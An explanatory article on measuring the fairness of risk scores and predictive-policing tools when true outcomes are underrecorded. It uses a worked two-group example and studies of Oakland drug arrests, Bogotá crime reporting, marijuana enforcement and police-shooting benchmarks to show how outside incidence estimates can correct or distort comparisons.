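# Assessing fairness when the true outcomes are unobserved: observed data alone or external incidence estimates

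## What does a fairness assessment need to know that the records do not show?

A fairness assessment compares how a decision system treats different groups, usually defined by race, sex, income or neighbourhood. The system might be a risk score that judges consult before releasing a defendant, or a model that picks patients for extra care. Most such comparisons count errors, which requires knowing the true outcome, such as whether the defendant commits another crime or whether the patient has the disease.

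Assessors very often have only a partial record of the true outcomes. Police forces record arrests rather than offences. Hospitals record diagnoses, and many people with diabetes have never been diagnosed, as Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of machine learning with such records. A person or incident marked as a case in the data is a recorded positive. The rest are a mixture of people who do not have the condition and people who have it but were never recorded. Computer scientists call such data positive-unlabelled.

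Assessors mostly compare groups on a few error measures. Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the system flags. A gap in recall between two groups means the system misses a larger share of one group's cases, and a gap in false positive rates means it needlessly troubles a larger share of one group's non-cases.

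These definitions all refer to true cases, and one equation links the true cases to the records:

recorded rate = prevalence × recording rate, or r = π × c

Prevalence (π) is the share of a group that has the condition, and the recording rate (c) is the share of those cases that end up in the records. Multiplying them gives r, the share of the group recorded as having the condition (r = πc). An assessor can count r but not π or c, so each group has one equation with two unknowns. For events over a period, such as burglaries or floods, incidence (the rate at which new cases arise) replaces prevalence and the equation keeps its form.

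### Two groups with identical records

Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 people and 400 recorded cases, so the recorded rate is 4 per cent in both. The assessor does not know that 800 people in A and 1,600 in B have the condition. The records therefore include half of the cases in A and a quarter of those in B, and the condition is twice as common in B.

A recording rate of a quarter is plausible. In *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) cite an estimate that clinicians diagnose only about 25 per cent of cases of intimate partner violence, and that the share varies across racial groups. They warn that underdiagnosis in one group but not another can make a condition look equally common in both.

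If 800 people in each group had the condition and half of them had a record, the files would contain 400 cases from each group. The files would look the same if the condition were twice as common in A but half as likely to be recorded there.

In the same example, a screening tool flags 1,500 people in each group, including 300 of the 400 recorded cases. The simplest approach is to assume that everyone without a record is a non-case, which Bekker and Davis call naive but still find in frequent use. Under this assumption, recall is 300 out of 400, precision is 300 out of 1,500, and the false positive rate is 1,200 out of 9,600. These rates are the same in both groups, so the tool passes every fairness test that compares them.

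Calculating the true figures requires an assumption about how the hidden cases are divided between flagged and unflagged people. The simplest is random recording within groups, which means that every true case in a group is equally likely to be recorded. The recorded cases are then representative of all the group's cases, so the tool flags hidden cases at the same rate as recorded ones, three out of four. It therefore flags 300 of the 400 hidden cases in group A and 900 of the 1,200 in group B. Counting recorded and hidden cases together, the 1,500 flagged people in A include 600 true cases, and the 1,500 in B include 1,200.

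| Measure | Records taken as truth, A and B | True value in A | True value in B | What the comparison requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 15% | 15% | 15% | Nothing beyond the records |
| Recall | 75% | 75% | 75% | Nothing more, under random recording within groups |
| Precision | 20% | 40% | 80% | Ratio of recording rates, for the ratio of precisions |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 9.8% | 3.6% | Prevalence level in each group |

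Most of the people the tool flags in A do not have the condition, while four out of five in B do. If a flag leads to something unpleasant, 900 people in A go through it needlessly, compared with 300 in B. The assessor could not see any of this in the original counts.

Researchers can check how much a measured gap differs from the true one only where they also have the correct labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports such a check on software that outlines objects in pictures, scored by how well its outline overlaps a reference outline. On one dataset, as label corruption rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the gap between subgroups shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the corrupted outlines, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against clean ones. Badly drawn outlines are a different fault from missing cases, but with either fault,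 an assessor who tries to close the measured gap could widen the true one.

### Which comparison needs which missing number

Recall is easier to estimate than the other measures. If cases are recorded at random within each group, the assessor can estimate a group's recall as the share of its recorded cases that the tool flagged. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, prove this for records that contain no false cases and give formulas for the other measures. The recall calculation uses neither prevalence nor the recording rate, so recall can be compared between groups even when their recording rates are very different.

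Precision is a different matter. The formula of Jain and colleagues is

precision = prevalence × recall ÷ flagged share

where the flagged share covers the whole group, recorded cases included. Since prevalence equals the recorded rate divided by the recording rate, true precision is just the precision computed from the records, divided by the recording rate. That gives 20 per cent divided by a half in A, and 20 per cent divided by a quarter in B. An assessor who wants only the ratio between the groups' precisions can manage with less: the ratio of the two recording rates is enough. It doesn't matter whether those rates are a half and a quarter or 80 and 40 per cent; B's precision is twice A's either way. (Relative prevalence, one group's prevalence divided by the other's, would serve equally well, because the recorded rates turn one ratio into the other.) Someone who measures the gap in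 percentage points does need the levels. With recording rates of 80 and 40 per cent the precisions would be 25 and 50 per cent, a gap of 25 points instead of 40.

The same division matters for risk scores. A model trained on records estimates the probability that a person has a record. Bekker and Davis note that, under random recording, the true risk is this output divided by the recording rate. An output of 0.2 then means a 40 per cent risk in A and an 80 per cent risk in B. Within one group, the division leaves the ranking of people unchanged, so such models can appear to work well. But a single cut-off applied to both groups treats people with very different risks alike.

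For the false positive rate the ratio of recording rates is no longer enough. Everyone whom the tool flags is either a case or a non-case, so the flagged share equals prevalence × recall plus (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate. Rearranged:

false positive rate = (flagged share − prevalence × recall) ÷ (1 − prevalence)

Prevalence affects both the numerator and the denominator of the false positive rate, and its effect does not cancel when groups are compared. Suppose the tool in the example flagged 1,800 people in B instead of 1,500, still including 300 recorded cases. With 800 true cases in A and 1,600 in B, the false positive rate would be 9.8 per cent in A and 7.1 per cent in B, so A would fare worse. With half as many true cases in each group, the ratio of recording rates would still be two to one, but the false positive rates would be 12.5 per cent in A and 13.0 per cent in B, so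 B would fare worse. An assessor who knew only that ratio, even exactly, could not tell which group has the higher false positive rate.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common summary of how well a score ranks people, also depends on levels. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Suppose that in both groups a recorded case scores higher than a random member of the group 80 per cent of the time. Jain and colleagues' correction subtracts half the prevalence and divides by one minus the prevalence, which raises 0.80 to about 0.83 in A and 0.86 in B.

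All of this assumes that recording is random within groups, which is doubtful. Whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on the severity of their symptoms and their socioeconomic status, as Bekker and Davis acknowledge. If the severe cases are the ones recorded, and the tool is best at spotting severe cases, then recall among recorded cases overstates the tool's overall recall. Suppose the tool catches only a quarter of the hidden cases in B, which would not show in the records. It then flags 300 recorded and 300 hidden cases out of 1,600, so recall in B is 37.5 per cent, half the recall among recorded cases.

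Recall also loses its privilege when the records contain people who are not cases. Suppose one recorded case in ten is false in each group, with prevalence still at 8 and 16 per cent. Jain and colleagues' more general formula then puts recall at about 82 per cent in A and 83 per cent in B, and the calculation now requires prevalence. The damage is small here. It can be much larger where false reports are common, because the recorded rate then has a second source:

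recorded rate = prevalence × recording rate + (1 − prevalence) × false recording rate

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) sets out a way to detect systemic harm from individual complaints. It expresses the reporting rates of a group's harmed and unharmed members relative to the population's average. Suppose a group complains 1.5 times as often as average, and its unharmed members complain at the average rate. If its harmed members complain at twice the average rate, half the group has suffered harm. If they complain at six times the average rate, a tenth of the group has.

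### Why more records of the same kind do not help

More data of the same kind would reduce sampling error but would not solve the problem in these examples, because the quantities of interest are not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data of the observed kind would determine its value. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) defines this formally. Two settings of the unknowns are observationally equivalent if they produce the same probability distribution of data, and a quantity is identified if it has the same value in any two observationally equivalent settings.

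In the example, a prevalence of 8 per cent with a recording rate of a half would produce the same records as a prevalence of 16 per cent with a rate of a quarter, or 4 per cent with complete recording. Only the product of prevalence and recording rate can be identified from the records. As Bekker and Davis explain, a missing label may mean that the condition is rare or that few cases get a label.

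Each group has at least the 400 cases in its records. Under random recording it has at most 2,000, because the tool flags 75 per cent of all cases and it flagged 1,500 people. Prevalence could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 20 per cent in each group separately, so the condition could be five times as common in B as in A, or the reverse. Precision could be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent. With ten million people per group instead of ten thousand, the assessor would know the 4 per cent, the 15 per cent and the 75 per cent almost exactly, but prevalence could still be anywhere from 4 to 20 per cent.

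*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* therefore calls label bias "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". This is correct if we make no assumptions, but the article also says that mild assumptions sometimes let an investigator assess the bias by comparing the recorded outcome with other health outcomes. The formal definition explains how this is possible. An assumption that rules out only some of the equivalent settings can still be useful, because a ratio can be the same in all the remaining settings even though the levels differ. Shanmugam and Pierson recover relative prevalence in this way by assuming that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whatever their group.

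### Unrecorded cases, selective labels and unreported incidents

Outcomes go missing in different ways, and the ways leave an assessor with different material to work with.

In groups A and B, the assessor has a complete list of people, but some of the true cases on it are not recorded as cases. Criminal justice is the most disputed example. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) study tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers train and test these tools on rearrest because nobody observes offending directly. Fogliato and colleagues call a person who reoffends without a new arrest a "hidden recidivist". The table that cross-classifies outcomes and predictions counts hidden recidivists as non-offenders. Moving them to the row for offenders changes the error rates but not the number of people flagged, so a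 tool that looks fair on rearrest can be unfair on reoffending.

The size of the recording gap depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, while black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement plays no major part. A recording rate estimated for one offence is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

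A related problem arises when the records measure a stand-in for the outcome of interest. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses the term label bias for cases where the relationship between the stand-in and the real outcome differs between groups. Its main example is a model that referred patients to a care programme based on predicted health spending. The model predicted spending well for every group, but black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care had reduced spending on their illnesses. The spending data had no missing cases, but spending was a worse measure of need for black patients than for white patients.

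Selective labels arise when a decision-maker's choice determines whose outcomes are observed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as the example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Unlike positive-unlabelled data, the records include both good and bad outcomes for released defendants, but they include no outcomes for detained defendants.

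*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that wanted to compare a lending model with its human loan officers. When the model would have refused an applicant whom an officer approved, the repayment history showed which was right. When the model would have approved an applicant whom an officer refused, there was no loan and so no repayment history. The data therefore could not test the model where it was more generous than the officers, although a fairness assessment may be mainly concerned with generosity towards people previously refused.

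*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a lending or hiring policy can learn to reduce the disparity among accepted people in a way that masks the true disparity. It also distinguishes hidden outcomes from hypothetical ones. An untested patient either has the disease or does not, so a true outcome exists even though nobody has observed it. A refused borrower never had a loan to repay, so the "true outcome" is a claim about what would have happened if the loan had been granted.

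There is not even a list of unreported incidents. If a tree falls across a pavement and nobody calls the city, the incident does not appear in any database. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses such calls from New York and Chicago. It points out that even when residents do report an incident, the city does not know when it began, and so does not know how long it took for someone to call.

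An analyst can sometimes restore a complete list by counting places instead of incidents. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, divide New York into 2,221 census tracts and ask whether each one's streets flooded in a storm. A tract without a report may have stayed dry or may have flooded without anyone reporting it, so the problem of unrecorded cases returns, with tracts in place of people. Agostini and colleagues stress that prevalence remains unidentified even if every flooded tract has the same chance of producing a report. Uniform recording helps with recall, but it does not separate the prevalence π from the recording probability c.

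### The benchmark problem

Liu and colleagues use the term "benchmark problem" for the difficulty of telling a low reporting rate from a low rate of actual incidents, and they find the same difficulty in criminal justice and healthcare. In research on policing, "benchmark" has long meant the population against which one compares police actions. The National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018), a review of evidence on American police strategies, mentions a study from the late 1990s in which black drivers made up 63 per cent of stops along Interstate 95 in Maryland. That figure is the probability that a stopped driver is black. To judge disparity, one must compare the probability that a black driver is stopped with the same probability for other drivers, which requires knowing who was on the road and at risk of a stop.

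*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) lists the residential population, licensed drivers, arrestees and reported crime suspects among the traditional benchmarks. Each can mislead in its own direction. The National Academies illustrate this with deaths during arrest. If police arrest one group too readily, dividing deaths by the inflated number of arrests understates that group's risk. Dividing by the general population instead mixes the effects of police conduct with those of every social cause of unequal offending. The population-based rate may be right for a question about inequality in society but wrong for one about police behaviour.

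Many studies of city services assume that incidents are equally common everywhere, so they attribute any difference in reports to differences in reporting. Liu and colleagues criticize this assumption and prove that the usual data cannot separate the incident rate from the reporting rate once an analyst discards duplicate reports of the same incident. Groups A and B have 400 records each, so an assessor who assumes equal prevalence infers equal recording, and one who assumes equal recording infers equal prevalence. Both then find equal precision and are wrong by a factor of two.

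Other studies use outside data on how often incidents actually occur. Liu and colleagues accept this approach in principle but say that sufficiently detailed data could be expensive to obtain. A survey that put prevalence at 8 per cent in group A and 16 per cent in group B would be enough to work out each group's true precision and false positive rate, provided that recording was random within each group and the survey counted the same condition in the same people.

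## How do outside estimates of incidence fill the gap, and where do they go wrong?

A survey can supply the number that the records lack. Since the recorded rate equals prevalence times the recording rate, an assessor who takes prevalence from outside can find the recording rate by division:

recording rate = recorded rate ÷ external prevalence, or c = r ÷ π

The assessor does this for each group separately. In the running example, 4 per cent of each group has a record, and a survey finds the condition in 8 per cent of group A and 16 per cent of group B. The recording rate is therefore 4 ÷ 8, or a half, in A and 4 ÷ 16, or a quarter, in B.

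Dividing the recorded precision of 20 per cent by the share of true cases that are recorded, 50 per cent in A and 25 per cent in B, gives an estimated precision of 40 per cent in A and 80 per cent in B. The estimated false positive rate is (15 − 0.75 × 8) ÷ 92 = 9.8 per cent in A and (15 − 0.75 × 16) ÷ 84 = 3.6 per cent in B.

These are the true values only if cases are recorded at random within each group, because a survey doesn't show whether the tool flagged the unrecorded cases.

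Now suppose the survey's publishers give only one figure for the whole population. Groups A and B together have 2,400 cases among 20,000 people, so the published figure of 12 per cent is accurate. An assessor who applies it to both groups gets a recording rate of a third, a precision of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 6.8 per cent in each, and so misses the real disparity. Any other single figure would also make the groups look equal, because their records are identical and only a difference in prevalence could distinguish them.

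Some surveys measure the recording rate directly by asking victims of crime whether they told the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite American figures for 2018: victims reported 63 per cent of robberies but only 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. An assessor can then divide the recorded rate by the recording rate to get incidence.

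### Spreading a national survey over one city

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. If police record a larger share of the crimes in some neighbourhoods, the forecasts will be skewed towards those neighbourhoods. Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this effect in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). For a measure of drug offences that did not come from the police, they used the National Survey on Drug Use and Health.

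They began with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographic make-up. They combined it with the survey's 2011 results to estimate how many drug users live in each square of a grid laid over Oakland. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform, so the number of users mostly followed population density. In police records, by contrast, two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

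Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, one of the largest vendors of such software, on the police records. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives the equation behind it, which in slightly fuller notation is:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the predicted crime rate in square n at time t, and μₙ is the square's long-run background rate. The sum adds a boost for each crime recorded earlier in the square, at time tᵢ. θ sets the size of the boost, and ω sets how fast it fades. Only recorded crimes enter the equation, so a square where police record more crimes gets a higher forecast even if no more crime happens there than elsewhere.

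The algorithm made a forecast for every day of 2011, and Lum and Isaac counted how often it would have flagged each square. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races. Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if extra patrols found extra crime. Each day they added 20 per cent to the crimes observed in flagged squares and fed the result into the next forecasts. Over time, the algorithm gave an increasingly high probability that most crime was in the squares it had already flagged.

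The Markup (2021), a news organisation, notes that the study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions, and the company says it does not forecast drug crime. The main statistical objection to the study is that people may not use drugs where they live. If people from all over Oakland travelled to West Oakland to buy and use drugs, the police map could be right about where drug crime happens and the survey-based map wrong.

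Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that research suggests most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. About 65 per cent of the Oakland incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum added that the feedback finding does not depend on accurate estimates of where drug crime occurs, because even if the records were representative at first, extra discoveries in flagged places would make them unrepresentative.

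The second part of this reply is correct, but it defends only the feedback finding, which depends on the 20 per cent increase that Lum and Isaac assumed and did not measure. The claim that the algorithm sends police to the wrong places still depends on the survey-based map. That map is even partly because a national survey gives rates for types of people, so two neighbourhoods with the same mix of residents get the same estimate however much their drug use differs. Lum and Isaac concede that national data will not fit Oakland perfectly. They still trust the survey more than police records, because it has a representative sample and health officials cannot arrest anyone who admits to using drugs. A gap of 200 to one leaves a lot of room for error in the local estimates, provided that most people use drugs near home.

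### Dividing by a reporting rate

Developers of predictive policing software responded to the Oakland study by noting that they train on crimes victims report, which depend less on where officers patrol. Akpinar and colleagues tested whether this removes the problem. They used a survey by the chamber of commerce of Bogotá, Colombia, which asks about 10,000 people in the city's 19 urban districts whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. Across districts in the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 per cent, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 per cent.

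Police reports can rank districts in the wrong order. In Usaquén, 18 per cent of residents were victims of crime, and 13 per cent of those victims went to the police. In Kennedy, 13 per cent of residents were victims, and 28 per cent of them went to the police. At these rates, police would hear from about 2.3 victims per 100 residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy, although crime was more common in Usaquén.

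Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then deleted crimes at random according to each district's reporting rate. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model chose 50 hot spots from a grid of one-kilometre squares, and because the crimes were simulated, the researchers knew where the true hot spots were. A model trained on all the crimes gave every district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén 20.4 per cent of its true number and Kennedy 126.1 per cent. For the model to choose a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 per cent of victims reported, the crime rate there had to be, on average, at least 2.7 times the minimum needed in Kennedy.

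Akpinar and colleagues then divided each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate, the correction that a victim survey makes possible. The number of hot spots per district moved closer to the true number, but the model often chose the wrong squares within a district. In Engativá, the crime level at which the model chose a square was further from the correct level after the correction than before.

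The reporting rates in this experiment were exactly right, so bad survey data cannot explain the failure. When few victims report, chance partly determines which squares their reports come from. Dividing by Usaquén's reporting rate of 13 per cent multiplies every forecast there by nearly eight, including the chance fluctuations. In a real city there would be a further error, since reporting also varies within districts. Akpinar and colleagues point out that measuring this variation would take representative surveys in hundreds of very small areas.

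Reporting rates in Bogotá showed no simple link to wealth. Usaquén, one of the city's richest districts, had the lowest rate, so an assessor who corrected the records by assuming that reporting was lowest in poor districts would have missed the largest error.

### Which behaviour should the survey count?

Even a survey that covers the right groups may not measure the behaviour that matters. Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, compared police records with the same national drug survey that Lum and Isaac used. They divided the rate of recorded marijuana incidents by an estimated rate of offending, based on days of use instead of people, and called this recording rate the enforcement rate. They then divided the enforcement rate for black people by the enforcement rate for white people in each county.

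One estimate of offending is the average number of days on which survey respondents of a given race, sex, age and poverty status used marijuana, multiplied by the number of such people in the county. By this measure, the enforcement rate in 2017–2019 was more than twice as high for black people as for white people in about 70 per cent of roughly 2,080 counties.

Repeating the calculation with days on which people bought marijuana in public reduced the number of counties with a ratio above two from 1,494 to 574. Among men aged 18 to 25 above the poverty line, 35 per cent of black users had bought in a public place, compared with 20 per cent of white users, and black users also bought more often.

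The two calculations suit different questions. Days of use are the right denominator for assessing how well arrests measure drug use, because buying in public is one reason arrests overstate the difference in drug use. Public purchases are more relevant for asking whether officers treat equally visible offences alike. Butcher and colleagues conclude that enforcement, at a minimum, falls on more visible activities, and that this affects black people disproportionately.

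*Racial Disparities in Arrests for Drug Violations in the US* (Butcher, Zilka and Weller, 2022) extends the comparison to other drugs. The disparities shrink when it uses admissions to drug treatment instead of days of use. Admissions may reflect serious drug problems better, but they also depend on who gets into treatment, so they too capture only some cases. The paper estimates about 12,000 days of marijuana use per recorded incident. This low enforcement rate means little by itself, since nobody expects an arrest for every day of use. The ratio of the rates between groups is more informative, because the choice of unit affects both groups alike and cancels.

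The survey has two weaknesses. It does not give respondents' counties, so Butcher and colleagues assume that people with the same characteristics use marijuana equally often everywhere, except in one version of their estimates, which separates metropolitan areas from others. Respondents also understate their drug use, and some evidence suggests that black respondents do so more. If they do, estimates of black people's offending would be too low and the enforcement ratio too high. Butcher and colleagues judge the likely understatement too small to explain the disparities.

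### Crime rates as the benchmark for police shootings

The choice of denominator matters most in the dispute over fatal police shootings in the United States. Relative to population, police shoot and kill black people about three times as often as white people. Cesario, Johnson and Terrill, in *Is There Evidence of Racial Disparity in Police Use of Deadly Force?*, object to using population. They argue that officers mostly shoot in particular situations, often involving violent crime, so a group that is in those situations more often will be shot more often even if officers treat everyone alike. They divided the shootings of 2015 and 2016 by 16 estimates of crime rates and found no systematic disparity against black people.

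Ross, Winterhalder and McElreath, in *Racial Disparities in Police Use of Deadly Force Against Unarmed Individuals Persist*, agree that an analyst must allow for differences in crime, but prove that this way of doing it can hide a real disparity. In their model, a share α of each group are armed criminals. Police kill an armed criminal with probability φ and anyone else with probability θ. Dividing all killings by the number of criminals gives, on average:

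killings per criminal = φ + θ × (1 − α) ÷ α

An analyst comparing φ between groups can ignore the second term only if police never kill unarmed people or everyone is a criminal. Otherwise, the term is smaller in a group with more crime, which makes that group look better treated than it is.

Suppose two groups each have a million people, with 20,000 armed criminals in one and 10,000 in the other, and police kill about ten unarmed people in each. The risk to unarmed people is practically the same. But dividing by the number of criminals gives ten per 20,000 in the first group and ten per 10,000 in the second, so the first group appears to face half the risk. Using crime rates from a national victim survey, Ross and colleagues calculate that this method multiplies the true disparity among unarmed people by about 0.38, so it would show no disparity even if police were 2.6 times as likely to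 kill an unarmed black person as an unarmed white person.

To fix this, they divide killings of armed people by the number of criminals and killings of unarmed people by the number of non-criminals. For armed people, they confirm Cesario and colleagues' result that killings are roughly in proportion to violent crime. For unarmed people, they find a strong disparity against black people with every crime measure they tried.

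Ross and colleagues are right that a count of criminals cannot be the population at risk for people who were not criminals. But their own result assumes that everyone killed while armed was a violent criminal and everyone killed while unarmed was not, which they admit is unlikely to hold exactly. Killings per non-criminal also depend on both how often police encounter people and how often an encounter ends in death. The result therefore shows a higher risk for unarmed black people, but not whether it comes from more frequent encounters, a higher chance of death in each encounter, or both.

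Tregle, Nix and Alpert (2018), in *Disparity Does Not Mean Bias*, say that separating disparity from bias would require knowing how often officers meet unarmed, non-aggressive people of each race, and that no national data on this exist. They compared seven available benchmarks. The ratios below are for 2015, and a ratio above one means that police killed black people at a higher rate.

| Benchmark | Black rate ÷ white rate | Main weakness |
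|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.0 | Includes people with no police contact |
| Police-initiated contacts | 3.4 | Most contacts come nowhere near the use of force |
| Traffic stops | 3.6 | Officers may stop one group more readily |
| Street stops | 2.5 | Officers may stop one group more readily |
| All arrests | 1.4 | Most arrests are for minor offences |
| Arrests for violent crime | 0.86 | Many fatal shootings do not begin with violent crime |
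| Arrests for weapons offences | 0.75 | Arrests depend on whom officers stop and search |

The number of shootings is the same in every row, yet the ratio ranges from 3.6 to 0.75. Analysts therefore need to justify their choice of benchmark independently of the result. *On Racial Disparities in Recent Fatal Police Shootings* (2019) argues that little hard evidence supports Cesario and colleagues' focus on murder, violent crime and weapons offences. It instead uses county arrests for all offences, which avoids choosing among offences but makes the benchmark depend on whom police arrest.

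The same problem affects studies that start from police stops. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) notes that police records include only encounters that escalated to a stop. If officers stop black people on weaker grounds, the extra stops can hide discrimination in the use of force, just as inflated arrest counts can.

### How external figures go wrong

The errors in these studies fall into a few types, some more serious than others. In the running example, corrected precision is five times the external prevalence, so the effect of each error is easy to calculate.

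| Outside figures for A and B | Fault | Precision in A and B | False positive rate in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 16% | None | 40% and 80% | 9.8% and 3.6% |
| 9.6% and 19.2% | Broad definition adds a fifth to both | 48% and 96% | 8.6% and 0.7% |
| 12% and 12% | One figure for both groups | 60% and 60% | 6.8% and 6.8% |
| 8% and 8% | Half of B's cases deny the condition | 40% and 40% | 9.8% and 9.8% |
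| 6% and 6% | Insurance claims miss people who see no doctor | 30% and 30% | 11.2% and 11.2% |

The survey may use a different definition from the records, or cover a different population, period or place. With the broad definition in the table, precision in B is still twice that in A, because the same proportional error in both groups cancels from the ratio. The error does not cancel from the ratio of false positive rates, which rises from under three to more than eleven.

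Differences in population rarely affect all groups equally. Household surveys miss people who are homeless or in jail, and one group may be overrepresented among them. The omission can be large. Reason's *How Many Daily Heroin Users Are There in the U.S.?* contrasts the national drug survey's estimate of 620,000 heroin users in 2010 with a White House drug office estimate of 1.5 million chronic users alone. The higher estimate was meant to include people who were outside the survey's sample, refused to take part or answered dishonestly.

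Recording rates can change quickly. Isaac cites research on New York, where police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003, after a change in enforcement strategy. A recording rate estimated in 1994 would have been useless in 2003. Victims change their behaviour too. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Reporting can also increase after a successful reform. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of policy in Bolivia, makes reporting depend on trust in institutions, so police records can rise while crime stays the same.

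Akpinar and colleagues note that even well-designed victim surveys usually record where victims live, but police need to know where the crimes occurred.

**Outside estimates can have too little detail for subgroups.** The pooled 12 per cent is the extreme case. The American victim survey covers around 95,000 households but publishes reporting rates only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas, so the published rates can't be used to compare districts within a city. Breaking a survey down further leaves very few cases in each group. The National Academies cite the 2000 national drug survey, in which only 29 of 58,647 respondents reported using heroin at least weekly. Analysts scaled these up to about 150,000 weekly users, so each respondent represented about 5,200 people. Twenty-nine respondents were too few for a useful comparison by race.

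Sampling error is a problem for common conditions too. If the survey in the running example interviewed 500 people from each group, its 95 per cent margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points in A and 3.2 in B. Precision would then lie between roughly 28 and 52 per cent in A and between 64 and 96 per cent in B.

Survey estimates can mislead when misreporting differs by group. Suppose 8 per cent of group A and 16 per cent of group B have the condition. If everyone in A answers honestly but half the cases in B deny having it, the survey finds 8 per cent in both groups and the tool looks fair. A larger sample would not help, because the extra respondents would misreport in the same way.

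**A benchmark shaped by the same bias.** An outside estimate is useful because it comes from a different process than the one that produced the records. Insurance claims do not provide this independence if the people doctors do not diagnose also make no claims. Arrests are not an independent benchmark for police conduct if officers arrest one group more readily. Ross and colleagues found a sign of this problem when they compared crime rates from police records and the victim survey. The police records showed a larger racial difference in almost every year and type of crime. Analysts who use police records as the benchmark will therefore tend to underestimate disparities in police use of force.

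Assessors can catch some of these errors by comparing the outside figure with the records. In the running example, if recording is random, the records limit prevalence to between 4 and 20 per cent. A survey figure of 24 per cent would imply a precision of 120 per cent, so under that assumption the survey and the records could not be measuring the same condition. But every figure in the table lies within those limits, including those that make the disparity disappear.

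### Assuming equal incidence, or sending observers

The easiest substitute for outside data is to assume that incidence is the same in every group. For comparing precision, this is equivalent to using a pooled survey figure, and it fails in the same way. *The Perils of Advocacy* (2023) criticises several studies on these grounds. The studies found that American police stop black drivers at higher rates and attributed the difference to police behaviour, assuming without testing that driving behaviour is the same across races. The criticism shows a gap in their argument, but not that driving behaviour differs.

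Assuming that crimes are equally likely to be recorded everywhere is just as easy. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) applies one reporting probability to every neighbourhood in Baltimore and lists this as a limitation because different probabilities would change the results. An informed guess about the differences may be no better, because studies of reporting point in different directions. Isaac cites a long-run study in which non-white victims were less likely to report crimes, while Akpinar and colleagues cite one in which assaults by black offenders on black victims had the highest reporting rate, 44 per cent, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairings.

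At the other end of the scale, researchers can go and count. Tregle and colleagues describe studies of racial profiling in which observers stood at busy intersections or watched highways and recorded the apparent race of each driver. This gives the population on the road, which a census cannot. Some teams also recorded who broke traffic laws, because a count of drivers is still the wrong benchmark if some groups speed more than others. (A cheaper alternative takes the drivers who were not at fault in two-car collisions as a rough random sample of everyone on the road.)

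Direct observation doesn't depend on honest answers or police records, but observers have to judge race by sight, and their counts apply only to the roads and hours they watched. The method also works only for behaviour in public. Observers can count speeding cars, but for undiagnosed illnesses or drug use at home, an assessor has to rely on what people disclose or on tests of a sample.

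## Can records alone show how much more common a condition is in one group?

Where no suitable survey exists, an assessor can try to use the records alone to estimate how much more common the condition is in one group. Besides listing cases, records usually contain other information about each person, which computer scientists call features. In a hospital's records, these include each patient's age, symptoms and past diagnoses.

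Suppose the assessor of groups A and B also knows who has a certain symptom. It occurs in 25 per cent of A and 75 per cent of B. In both groups, people with the symptom have a 20 per cent risk of the condition and people without it have a 4 per cent risk. This gives the same 800 cases in A and 1,600 in B as before. With half of A's cases and a quarter of B's in the records, the assessor sees the following:

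| | People in A | Recorded in A | People in B | Recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the symptom | 2,500 | 250 (10%) | 7,500 | 375 (5%) |
| Without the symptom | 7,500 | 150 (2%) | 2,500 | 25 (1%) |
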